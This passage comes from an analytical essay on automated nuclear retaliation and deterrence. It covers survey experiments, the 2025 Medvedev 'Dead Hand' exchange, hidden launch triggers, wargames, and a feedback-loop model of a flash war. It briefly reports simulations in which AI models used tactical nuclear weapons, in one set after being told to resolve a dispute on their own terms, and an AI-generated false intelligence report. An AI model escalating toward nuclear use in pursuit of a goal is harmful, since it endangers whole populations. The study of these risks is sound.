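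A weapon's appearance can impress a rival who lacks technical evidence, but it can also mislead. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, whose decks were crowded with missiles and guns, looked more powerful than American ships that carried better missiles hidden in their hulls. Software has no appearance, so a government that wanted to impress a rival with an AI retaliation system would have to stage a test, perhaps by letting foreign observers watch the system choose a response to a simulated attack. But the observers would know that the government had picked the simulation, and they could not tell from the result whether a learned model, a short list of rules or a human officer had made the choice. Even if the test convinced them, the government could change the software afterward.

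## Whether announcing an automated system makes a nuclear threat more credible

A government that cannot stage a convincing test can still announce that it has an automated retaliation system and has switched it on. In theory this should frighten a rival more than an ordinary nuclear threat, because the system would retaliate even if the country's leader lost his nerve. The earlier first-strike example assumed that learning about the system would raise the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 5 to 90 percent. No historical case tests that assumption, so the best evidence about how people would react comes from survey experiments.

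### A threat to protect a conquest

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) presented British respondents with a crisis set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound by treaty to help defend. Vladimir Putin is still in power, and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

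Respondents read one of two accounts of how Russia would carry out the threat. In the first, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to his military. In the second, Putin announces that the response is completely automated. Russian AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The agencies again confirm the order, and also that "the automated nuclear weapons launch system has been turned on".

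This imaginary system is much more aggressive than Perimeter. It would use nuclear weapons first, to protect a conquest, while Putin was alive and able to change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz chose an offensive threat because many scholars think such threats rarely work. A state that carried one out against a nuclear-armed rival would risk its own destruction, so the rival has good reason to expect a bluff. If automation makes even this kind of threat more believable, it helps the state overcome that doubt.

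The researchers measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would still support Britain joining NATO missile and air strikes. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO stayed behind the line.

They ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, they surveyed 800 British citizens, each of whom read only one version of the threat, automated or human-controlled. In February 2024, they surveyed about 1,060 more and dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real system might well include an override. In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament (MPs) answered questions about the same shortened versions. Because the group was small, each MP read both, in random order.

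| Respondents | Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross it | Chance of nuclear use by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | Support about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

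Automation made the threat more believable to the public. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a summary for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a rise of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 people. This figure is probably from the second study, which would mean the effect persisted after the sentence about the computer having the final say was removed.

The effect on policy was weaker. Even in the first study, 42 to 47 percent of respondents supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read. The second study found a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. This does not show that the effect had disappeared, but it leaves open the possibility that people back down mainly when they believe nobody can stop the machine. A government would find that part of an announcement the hardest to prove.

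Schwartz and Horowitz also predicted that automation would make people feel more threatened by Russia and more willing to spend money on defence and keep British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed respondents so much that automation could add little. They did not ask whether Britain should automate its own forces, which is how Kahn expected a rival to react.

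### Fear of accidents

The public's fear of accidents makes the results harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might help Russia, since a target that fears an accident may be more inclined to give way. But NATO's restraint should depend on how much intervening would add to the risk it faces. That additional risk is *a* − *b*, where *a* is the chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes and *b* is the chance of a mistaken launch if it does not. In the first study, automation raised *a* by 12.3 points and *b* by slightly more, so on average the additional risk of intervening did not grow.

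By this arithmetic, automation should not have made anyone more willing to back down. Some respondents may have reacted to the general danger without comparing the two risks. Others may have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, or that an accident was more likely with NATO aircraft near Russian radars. A government that wanted to use the fear of accidents to make its rival back down would need the rival to make one of these assumptions. A rival that believed the system would stay on and might misfire at any time would expect little safety from conceding, and might decide to attack the system.

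### Why the MPs gave way to a threat they found no more likely

The MPs' answers are more puzzling, because they thought nuclear use equally likely whether Putin or a computer was in charge, but were about nine percentage points less willing to cross the line when it was the computer. In a group of 117, that is a net shift of about ten people. The result is statistically significant, since a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time if automation had no effect, but it comes from a single small sample.

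Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a program as they can with a person. An MP could give 39 percent as the best guess in both cases and still worry that the true figure for the computer was far higher. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite.

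The comparison with Pascal does not quite work. If nuclear war counted as an infinite loss, a 39 percent chance under Putin's own control would already be reason enough to back down, and automation could add nothing. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't change an ordinary calculation of expected losses either. If an MP is confident that the chance is 39 percent with Putin in charge, but thinks it is equally likely to be 9 or 69 percent with a computer, the average is still 39 percent, so the expected loss is the same. The explanation needs something more, such as ambiguity aversion, the common preference for known odds over unknown ones. MPs may well have that preference, but the survey does not establish it.

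The other explanation is political. Backing down from the defence of an ally is embarrassing, and an MP might find it easier to justify to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to yet another threat from Putin. This would account for the results even if the two threats seemed equally dangerous. It would also mean that Russia benefited only if voters knew about the machine, so a secret system, or one that Moscow revealed only in a private message to the British government, would not give MPs this excuse.

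A third possibility is that the survey's design influenced the answers. MPs who read both versions could easily see that automation was the difference, and may have felt that their answers should differ too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found this kind of design gives valid results despite such worries.

The MPs also did not rate the risk of an accident as significantly higher with automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing such a system would undergo. If so, leaders might be less hesitant to automate their own forces than one would expect from opinion polls, though the average MP is not an expert on nuclear weapons.

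Schwartz and Horowitz also tested a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO away without saying that he would use nuclear weapons. Respondents found it less credible and less effective than either explicit threat. Among the MPs, making the threat explicit raised the estimated chance of nuclear use by about four points, while automating it added less than one. A leader who wanted to frighten politicians like these could therefore get most of the effect by stating the threat explicitly, without automating it.

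### A confirmed system and a claimed one

In all of these experiments, every respondent who read about automation was told that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on, and that Putin had announced what would trigger it. Schwartz and Horowitz deliberately removed doubt about the system's status so that they could compare strong versions of both threats, and they left the effect of doubt to later research. The experiments therefore show how a known system might affect a threat's credibility, but they do not measure the effect of a secret system or of a government's unsupported claim to have one.

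A rough calculation suggests how much doubt could matter. Suppose a rival assigns probability *c* to the claim being true, and would face an ordinary explicit threat if it were false. If confirmed automation adds 12.3 points to the rival's estimate of nuclear use, a doubtful claim adds 12.3 × *c*, or about 3.7 points when *c* is 30 percent.

In the first-strike example, where a known system added 85 points, a 1 in 21 chance that the system existed was enough to deter the attacker. If a known system adds 12.3 points, the chance has to be about one in three. If the effect is as small as it was among the MPs, even certainty that the system exists would not deter the attacker.

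This comparison probably understates how much automation could strengthen the threat of a second strike. In the survey, the computer replaced a living leader who could have given the order himself. If an attack had killed the leadership, they could not order retaliation, so automation should raise the chance of it by much more. Schwartz and Horowitz say that researchers still need to test their findings outside the kind of crisis they studied, and they mention deterring decapitating attacks only as a theoretical possibility.

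Schwartz and Horowitz write in War on the Rocks that their results suggest a target might consider backing down even if it saw only a reasonable chance that the automation was real. This is plausible and fits the general logic of deterrence by suspicion, but their surveys don't directly support it, because no respondent had to judge a doubtful claim. A claim that the target disbelieves might even weaken the threat, since a leader who is bluffing about automation may also be bluffing about the rest of the threat.

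### Why a real announcement is hard to believe

The usual illustration of this kind of commitment is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it happen. A government that announces automated retaliation is asking its rival to believe that it has given up the choice not to retaliate, but the rival cannot see whether this is true.

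A state that announces an automated retaliation system is also asking its rival to believe that it has kept no way to stop the system. The state could fairly easily show that software can launch a missile, but the commitment depends on nobody being able to stop the launch, which a demonstration cannot establish. Programmers could leave a hidden override, and a general could disconnect a cable. Even if the rival had perfect intelligence that the system was on at noon, it would not know whether the system was still on at midnight.

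A state could try to make its announcement more credible by letting its rival read the program. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is highly unlikely, because the state would fear that the rival might find a weakness in the code. The rival would also have to verify that the code it read was the code the system actually runs, which the announcement does not help it do.

Horowitz had already written about automation and deterrence in "When Speed Kills" (2019), an article on lethal autonomous weapons. The abstract of his talk on the subject, GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, highlights two features of such weapons: they can operate faster, and they can reduce human control over battlefield choices. A rival might be able to judge a system's speed from exercises and tests. Reduced control is much harder to observe because it concerns what people could do in a situation that has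 not yet arisen. Yet a threat like Putin's in the survey depends mainly on reduced control. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the 2019 article for the point that uncertainty about whether an automated system is on could make a threat less effective.

Rivals also know that leaders dislike giving up control. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that leaders generally try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and that armed forces want full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. Perimeter's history supports him, since Soviet commanders probably left the final launch step to officers. A foreign government that knows this history would have reason to doubt a Russian leader who claimed to have automated that step too in order to hold on to Estonia.

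Bluffing is easy, and the more automation makes a threat more credible, the more tempting it is to claim it falsely. Schwartz and Horowitz think reputation discourages bluffing, because rivals will distrust a state they have caught lying and may believe one whose earlier claims proved true.

A false claim to have switched on an automated system is hard to expose. If Russia made such a claim and NATO aircraft crossed the line without triggering a launch, Russia could say that it had switched the system off at the last minute out of concern for humanity, or that the aircraft had not quite met the trigger condition. An honest government would find it just as hard to earn a reputation for honesty, because only a nuclear launch would prove conclusively that the system had been on. If the rival gave way, nobody would learn whether the claim had been true.

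### What could make the claim more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz think a rival is more likely to believe such an announcement from a government that is losing a war and has reason to gamble, or from an autocrat who is known to distrust his own army. Rapid progress in AI also makes the claim more technically plausible. These circumstances make it easier to believe that a leader has taken the risk of automating, but they are not evidence that a particular system is on.

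A leader could also stake his reputation on the threat by announcing the system publicly. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down from a public threat an audience cost, because the domestic audience that saw the leader make the threat imposes it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds some audience costs even in autocracies. However, automation may weaken this penalty. A president who says he will launch and then does not has visibly broken his word, but if he had said that a computer would decide, he could blame the computer.

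Private messages might be more persuasive in some cases, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that they can add to credibility. They also suggest that a government might deliberately remain ambiguous, as the United States does about whether it would defend Taiwan. It could then create some fear of automation without all the diplomatic harm of announcing it. In their own experiments, however, vagueness made Putin's threat less effective, though that threat was vague about whether Russia would use nuclear weapons at all, not about who would order their use.

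Intelligence would be the strongest support for a government's claim to have an automated system. An intercepted order to activate the system, or a report from an officer who had helped install it, would be more convincing than any speech. But a government that wants its rival to believe the claim has a strong reason to let the rival intercept such an order. The rival's intelligence agencies would have to work out, during a crisis, whether they had been meant to find the evidence. In the survey, the agencies had already done this and reached a definite answer. Real agencies would be more likely to report a probability, along with some disagreement about it.

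### Medvedev and the "fabled" Dead Hand

The closest thing to a real case is a social media exchange in the summer of 2025. US President Donald Trump had given Russia a deadline to end its war in Ukraine or face new sanctions. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused him of "playing the ultimatum game". Trump called Medvedev a failed former president and told him to watch his words. On 31 July, Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", in the translation published by The Wire.

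The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines "to be positioned in the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. Smith, Volskyi and Lukovenko (2025) noted in *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* that he did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, where they were going, or which of Medvedev's remarks had provoked him.

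Medvedev's remark was very different from the announcement in the survey. He did not say that the system was working or switched on, or what would trigger it. He also called it "fabled", an odd word to use if he wanted others to take the weapon seriously. Press reports differed on what he meant. Smith and colleagues described an automated system for controlling Russia's nuclear weapons, while The Wire described a semi-automated one for launching missiles if the leadership had been eliminated. This difference matters for deterrence because readers of the two reports would have formed different ideas of whether a human could still prevent a launch.

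He also lacked the authority to make such a threat binding. Smith and colleagues wrote that his influence in Russian politics was limited. On 4 August, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Putin determined foreign policy and that Putin's position was the definitive one (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025). *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025) reported that the Kremlin also played down the importance of the submarines. If Moscow wanted Washington to fear an active automated system, this was a poor way to do it. But a government can benefit from letting a minor figure make a threat that it can later disown.

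Specialists disagree about how seriously to take the American reply. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers the exchange mostly cheap talk, meaning messages that are easy to send and serve largely domestic purposes. In CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*, she points out that the United States has 14 submarines armed with nuclear ballistic missiles and usually keeps four or five on patrol. Since their positions are secret, outsiders could not confirm that any of them had moved. She still warns that vague messages on social media could cause a dangerous misunderstanding in a crisis, when time is short and distrust is high.

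In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, a comment for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Lavikainen (2025) considers the reply a calculated and useful signal. He argues that Trump probably had help from his national security staff, because the message was carefully worded and gave Medvedev's correct title, which Trump did not seem to know in an interview soon afterwards. Lavikainen thinks the order probably improved the submarine force's readiness somewhat, but that the change was too small to give Russia a reason to respond. Moving bombers would have been more visible but, in his view, needlessly provocative.

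The wording is reasonable evidence that advisers were involved. It is much weaker evidence that any submarine changed course, and Lavikainen himself says the operational details are unclear. Williams's caution is better supported on that point. The two readings are compatible, since a government can carefully compose a message that requires it to give up very little.

The submarines nevertheless made a stronger basis for a threat than the Dead Hand did. Russia could not verify that two submarines had moved on Trump's order, but it already knew that the United States had armed submarines at sea that could retaliate either way. Medvedev's threat depended on the Dead Hand retaliating automatically, and outsiders do not know how automatic the system is or whether it is normally on.

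The episode shows that a public allusion to a half-known system can contribute to a nuclear counter-signal, but it is poor evidence that such an allusion can coerce anyone. Trump responded with a threat of his own and made no visible concession. He referred only to "highly provocative statements", so the Dead Hand may not have been what provoked him. Every respondent in the Estonian scenario knew what the other side would have to do to trigger the system. Medvedev did not say this, so even an American official who believed his whole post would not have known which actions to avoid.

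## What happens when a rival cannot see what would trigger retaliation

Medvedev's post left out what would trigger the Dead Hand. This can make a rival more careful than a clear warning would, because the rival doesn't know how far it can safely go. It can also lead the rival to trigger retaliation by accident. Which happens depends on what the rival believes and how badly it wants to attack.

### A system that fires at 60

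Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures the severity of an attack, with a brief cyber intrusion near the bottom and an all-out nuclear strike at the top. A state's automated system launches at any score of 60 or more.

If the state announces this trigger and its rival believes the announcement, the rival can attack at a severity of up to 59 without setting off the system. If the rival knows about the system but not the trigger, and thinks the trigger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 40 to 100, it will estimate the risk of setting off the system with an attack of severity *x* as (*x* − 40)/60. At 59 this is 19/60, or about 32 percent, so the rival may hold back further, perhaps to 40, where it sees no risk. A rival that does not know the system exists has no reason to hold back because of it, so it attacks at 80 and sets it off.

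A rival that suspects a hidden trigger will be cautious only if the consequences of holding back are tolerable. Suppose it is losing a conventional war, and only an attack of severity 70 would save it. Defeat would mean a loss of 60, and nuclear retaliation a loss of 100. If the trigger is public, the rival knows that attacking will bring retaliation, so it accepts defeat. If the trigger is hidden, the rival sees a 50 percent risk of retaliation at severity 70, an expected loss of 50, so it attacks. It goes past the trigger under the same uncertainty that stops a less desperate rival at severity 40.

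A rival might also advance in small steps and watch what happens. It estimates that going from 40 to 45 carries a risk of about 8 percent. If nothing happens, it rules out a trigger below 45 and puts the risk of the next step, to 50, at 9 percent. The risk rises to 10 percent for the step to 55 and 11 percent for the step to 60. This fourth step starts a nuclear war, although no single step looked reckless.

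The two sides also have to score an attack the same way. Suppose the trigger is publicly set at 60, but the system's sensors can overstate severity by five points. An attack that the rival intends as a 57 could then register as a 62 and set off retaliation, so the rival would have to stay at 54 or below to be safe. A learned model might have no single number to announce, because its output could depend on combinations of readings that its owner has never tested.

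### Why governments stay vague

If a government announces what would trigger retaliation, its rival learns what it can get away with. In the example, announcing the trigger makes every attack up to 59 safe for the rival, and vagueness removes that assurance. Vagueness also lets the government judge an attack after it happens. The government can decide that a borderline incident was an accident, or that retaliation would make things worse, without appearing to abandon a line it had drawn in public.

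The main argument against vagueness is that a rival may guess wrong, especially if it badly wants to believe that an attack would be safe. A rival may also try to reduce its uncertainty. An essay published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, considers how states might act if AI-driven deception left them constantly unsure of the nuclear balance. They could be less tempted to strike first, but they could also engage in arms racing and gather intelligence more aggressively. The essay leaves open which effect would be stronger.

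North Korea has combined a vague trigger with a supposedly automatic response. It declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". A foreign government cannot tell whether hacking a military network or dropping a conventional bomb on a radio station would count as endangering the system. "Automatically" might also refer to standing orders for officers, with no software involved.

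Johnson reports in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that Russian strategists working on the country's military doctrine proposed a more specific trigger, which would treat an attack on early-warning systems as a sign of an impending nuclear attack. The final version of the doctrine left this out. Foreign planners cannot know whether Russia rejected the rule or only decided not to publish it.

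### When a machine applies the rule

Much of the case for vagueness depends on a person applying the rule. If software applies it, somebody has to choose an exact trigger in advance, even for borderline cases that diplomats preferred to leave open. The policy is then vague only to outsiders. It keeps one advantage, since a rival considering an attack of severity 59 still can't be sure that it is safe. But the owner can no longer overlook an attack of severity 61 that turns out to be a mistake.

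The rival may also get no warning. Human governments usually react as an opponent approaches a line. They protest, put forces on alert or send private messages, and the opponent learns from each reaction that the next step is more dangerous. An automated system with its trigger set at 60 does not react to a rival's first three steps, then launches at the fourth. The owner's diplomats could still issue warnings, but only if somebody had told them about the trigger.

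Threats that leave something to chance usually work by frightening both sides into looking for a way out, so at least one side must still be able to stop. In most accounts of Perimeter, a human officer carries out the last step and could stop the launch if given the time and authority to refuse. A system without that human step could be stopped only while the leaders were alive and willing to switch it off.

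When a state automates retaliation but can't show that it has, Johnson compares it to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. He expects such a hidden commitment to make crises less stable. The comparison fits a fully automated system that nobody can switch off better than it fits any system a nuclear state is known to have.

### Moves that are hard to interpret

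Rivals misread each other even when AI is not involved. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014) describes a simulated conflict in which China moved its DF-31 long-range nuclear missiles out of their garrisons to keep them safe. The American side took this as a show of resolve and sent missile submarines out of port. China then moved its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea as a signal, but American intelligence never noticed them.

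AI adds possible explanations for any move. If an uncrewed vessel enters disputed waters, a government may have sent it there deliberately, or the vessel's navigation software may have made an error. If a rival's forces suddenly stop advancing, the pause could be an offer to negotiate or a computer fault. If a state withdraws a few ships to calm a crisis, the other side's software may classify the withdrawal as ordinary traffic.

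Johnson argues that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. In a crisis, governments often try to show that they are willing to fight but would rather not. Software that pursues a fixed goal might register the threat without recognizing that the government wants to avoid a fight. Johnson cites as support a 2020 RAND wargame report, which is still one of the main sources for this idea.

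### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous weapons might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict. Human players acted out a future crisis in East Asia that set China against the United States and its allies, with large numbers of autonomous systems on both sides. Fukuda described the players' moves in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute.

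The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system advising Chinese commanders, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese forces then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode. China only watched. It next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. This bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it.

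After the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Nobody had died yet, but the United States and Japan decided China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

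This resembles the example with the hidden trigger, except that people applied the rule. Fukuda suggests that attacking uncrewed craft may have seemed low-risk because no one was on board, but the attacks crossed the other side's limit. Before the submarine sank, the players had several chances to protest or reconsider, which a fully automated response would not have given them.

RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame, and that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Fukuda explains that RAND considered escalation least likely when humans made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting, and most likely when machines made the decisions and humans were in the line of fire. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement and the Chinese side to the second. But the safer arrangement left the United States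 and Japan reacting to China's moves.

Players also used autonomous settings to signal resolve. Such a signal is hard to read because an observer can see a warship but not the mode its software is in. China's calm reaction to the exercises gives no sign that the signal worked. RAND calls its report exploratory, and the game involved conventional forces. The game is evidence of how people might react to puzzling machine decisions, but not of how real software would behave or how often such a crisis would go wrong.

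### What later games add

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more direct test of what happens when a rival's use of AI is unknown. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played Green, a nuclear state whose ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear state. The researchers scripted Purple's moves. Purple began with pressure, then fired missiles at the ally's bases, and finally struck Green and its ally with conventional weapons, hitting targets including Green's early-warning radars. One group of players received intelligence about how far Purple had integrated AI into its national security system, while the other group did not know.

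The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation or in the average severity of their first responses. But the group with the intelligence chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players without the intelligence preferred mid-level moves that would test Purple's abilities and resolve. These made up 60 percent of their choices and 36 percent of the informed group's. After the large conventional strikes, the uninformed players also chose a significantly harsher conventional response, arguing that it was best to "escalate to de-escalate".

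Probing of this kind would make a hidden trigger dangerous, since each muted response encourages another step. The result is tentative. With 29 players and several comparisons, one significant difference could be due to chance. The informed players also seem to have learned that the two sides' AI was evenly matched, which may have reassured them more than simply being informed.

The players' choice of targets could also lead to an accident. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working with old information and giving worse advice. CSIS warns that blinding a rival could set off a dead hand. For example, loss of contact with the leadership was one of Perimeter's conditions for launch. An attacker who did not know that might have cut the lines to prevent retaliation and made it more likely.

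Other games have used AI models as players. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI-run American security council and a human one each handled a simulated crisis over Taiwan. China invaded when it faced the AI council, which was more cautious, but backed down when the human council acted aggressively early in the crisis. This suggests that AI does not always escalate, but caution can also cause a war if the other side takes it for weakness. Each council played only one crisis, which is too few to show that these results are typical.

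The National Security Institute reversed the roles in a November 2025 game, in which NATO defence attachés faced a Russia run by an off-the-shelf AI system. The institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that the system behaved coherently as an international crisis unfolded and put realistic pressure on the attachés through ambiguous and deniable actions in the Arctic. But it was poor at imitating the psychology of Russian leaders and the friction between Russian institutions. An AI system can therefore make moves that look purposeful without reasoning as the leaders behind it would, which could mislead a rival who has studied those leaders for years.

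Kenneth Payne simulated nuclear crises between AI models. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, although full-scale nuclear war was rare, according to King's College London's summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The action could differ from the signal, so an opponent that saw only the signal might not know what was coming.

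*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a much smaller set of games that began quite differently. Two AI-run nuclear states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still avoided war. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

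League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have found the cause. Their players could describe any move, while Payne's chose from a menu, which may also have mattered. But if the objective did make the difference, it would act much like a hidden trigger condition. A rival could test a copy of the same model a thousand times and still predict the owner's version badly, because the rival would not know what instructions the owner had given it.

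### Two automated systems reacting to each other

When both sides automate, each system's output can become the other's input. Writers who worry about a "flash war" usually compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in just over half an hour. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another's sales faster than people could follow.

A simple model shows when such a loop keeps escalating. Suppose software sets the alert levels of two states, A and B. A's software raises A's level by *a* times any rise in B's, and B's software raises B's level by *b* times any rise in A's. If a false reading raises A's level from 0 to 10, B's reaction causes a further rise in A of 10 × *a* × *b*, and each later round multiplies the rise by *a* × *b* again. The rises shrink and A's level settles if *a* × *b* is less than 1, but they keep growing if it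 is more than 1. With both factors at 0.8, A settles at about 28. With both at 1.2, A reaches 75 after three rounds, which is past a trigger set at 60.

Secrecy makes this difficult to prevent because the outcome depends on the product of the two factors, and each government knows only its own. A factor of 0.9 is safe if the rival also uses 0.9, but if the rival uses 1.3, the product is 1.17 and the alert keeps rising. Neither government could discover this problem by testing its own software.

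One government can still reduce the danger alone. If A lowers its factor from 0.9 to 0.7, the product falls to 0.91 even if B does not cooperate. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion about drones and uncrewed vessels. They recommended that the United States and its allies adopt new safety rules even if China refused to agree or broke its promise, partly to avoid escalation driven by algorithms.

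The stock market is a poor guide to how a flash war would end. In 2010, a five-second trading pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the fall in prices, and exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices. Nuclear rivals have no shared authority that could impose a pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The analogy also makes nuclear war look too easy to start, because trading programs interact many times a second, whereas bombers take hours to move and Perimeter was designed to wait for actual explosions. A fast loop of automated reactions is more likely in cyber or missile defence, where Fukuda thinks machines will have to react without waiting for people. That loop could then affect nuclear forces by raising an alert or damaging a warning system.

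Players in the CSIS game thought a runaway loop unlikely for another reason. Wars are rare, so software trained on past data should treat extra surveillance flights as routine. This is reasonable for a statistical model that nobody has adjusted, but the designers of a warning system know that missing one attack could be fatal, and they may adjust the software to give rare dangers more weight. The players also assumed that a human would be involved, which would slow the loop if that person had time to question the software.

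Separate RAND research for the US Air Force found that a single technology is seldom the main cause of a deterrence failure and more often helps make one possible. The risk was greatest where several technologies together made familiar problems worse. Two interacting programs would be most dangerous in a crisis that had already frightened both governments.

### What American and Chinese analysts assume

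In 2018, RAND researchers warned that the perceived potential of a rival's AI would affect deterrence whether or not the capability existed. American analysts disagree about how to assess China's case, and even draw opposite conclusions from Chinese leaders' tight control over nuclear weapons.

Johnson thinks this makes automation more attractive to Beijing, because AI could help leaders keep central control without giving launch authority to officers. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than democratic ones to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else, and cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System". Both arguments infer what China will do from its type of government. Johnson noted that open sources contained no unambiguous evidence that China was using AI in its nuclear command system or planned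 to soon.

The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* is more suspicious, describing Beijing as "building the capabilities while declining to define the limits". It cites AI for managing warships, language models that evaluate threats, and autonomous systems for surveillance and strikes. The suspicion is understandable, but it goes beyond the evidence on nuclear launch. None of these systems is for launching nuclear weapons, and Xi accepted one limit in 2024 when he agreed that humans must control the decision to use them.

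Chinese assumptions about American automation are harder to establish. In a 2021 position paper quoted by War on the Rocks (2026), China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage global stability, but this was a general concern and not a claim that the United States has automated retaliation. Johnson links China's investment in AI decision support to a wish to respond faster and more reliably to a disarming attack. If he is right, Chinese planners take an American first strike seriously, but outsiders can infer little from this about how automated those planners think American forces are.

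So the public evidence does not show that either side assumes the worst case. The CSIS players, who acted for an invented country, did not rate nuclear war as more likely when Purple's AI was unknown, although they probed more and struck harder with conventional weapons. Johnson describes a less reassuring precedent, VRYAN, a Cold War computer program meant to warn Soviet leaders of an American first strike. Officials often fed it biased data, and its results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

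According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between China and the United States during the American operations against Iran in spring 2026, though outsiders cannot easily judge how close they came. In September the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. An American official could use it to ask whether a threatening move was deliberate, but if software had recommended the move, the Chinese official who answered might not know why.

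## What happens when commanders cannot see why an AI system advises them

If an official cannot tell a rival why software recommended a move, the official probably didn't know why when the recommendation arrived either. Yet someone had to accept or reject it, perhaps within minutes. Governments that promise to keep a human in nuclear command are relying on that person to notice bad advice. The best-known evidence that people can do this is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm.

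### The false alarm of 1983

Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, handled data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, its computers reported an intercontinental missile coming from the United States, and later four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was responsible for notifying his superiors of an attack. He judged the reports false and waited for confirmation of an attack, but none came. Investigators later found that a rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits had caused the false alarm.

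Petrov gave three reasons for his decision, none of which came from the satellite data. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, so five missiles made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had also not picked up any missiles after several minutes.

Petrov's reasons were not equally good. His doubts about the system were sound. The radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation meant little at first and became reassuring only as time passed. His belief about first strikes was an assumption about American plans, at a time when Soviet leaders feared a small, fast attack meant to kill them. Five intercontinental missiles, which would take half an hour to arrive, would have been an odd choice for such an attack. But the same assumption would have led Petrov to doubt a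 real attack that began with a few missiles.

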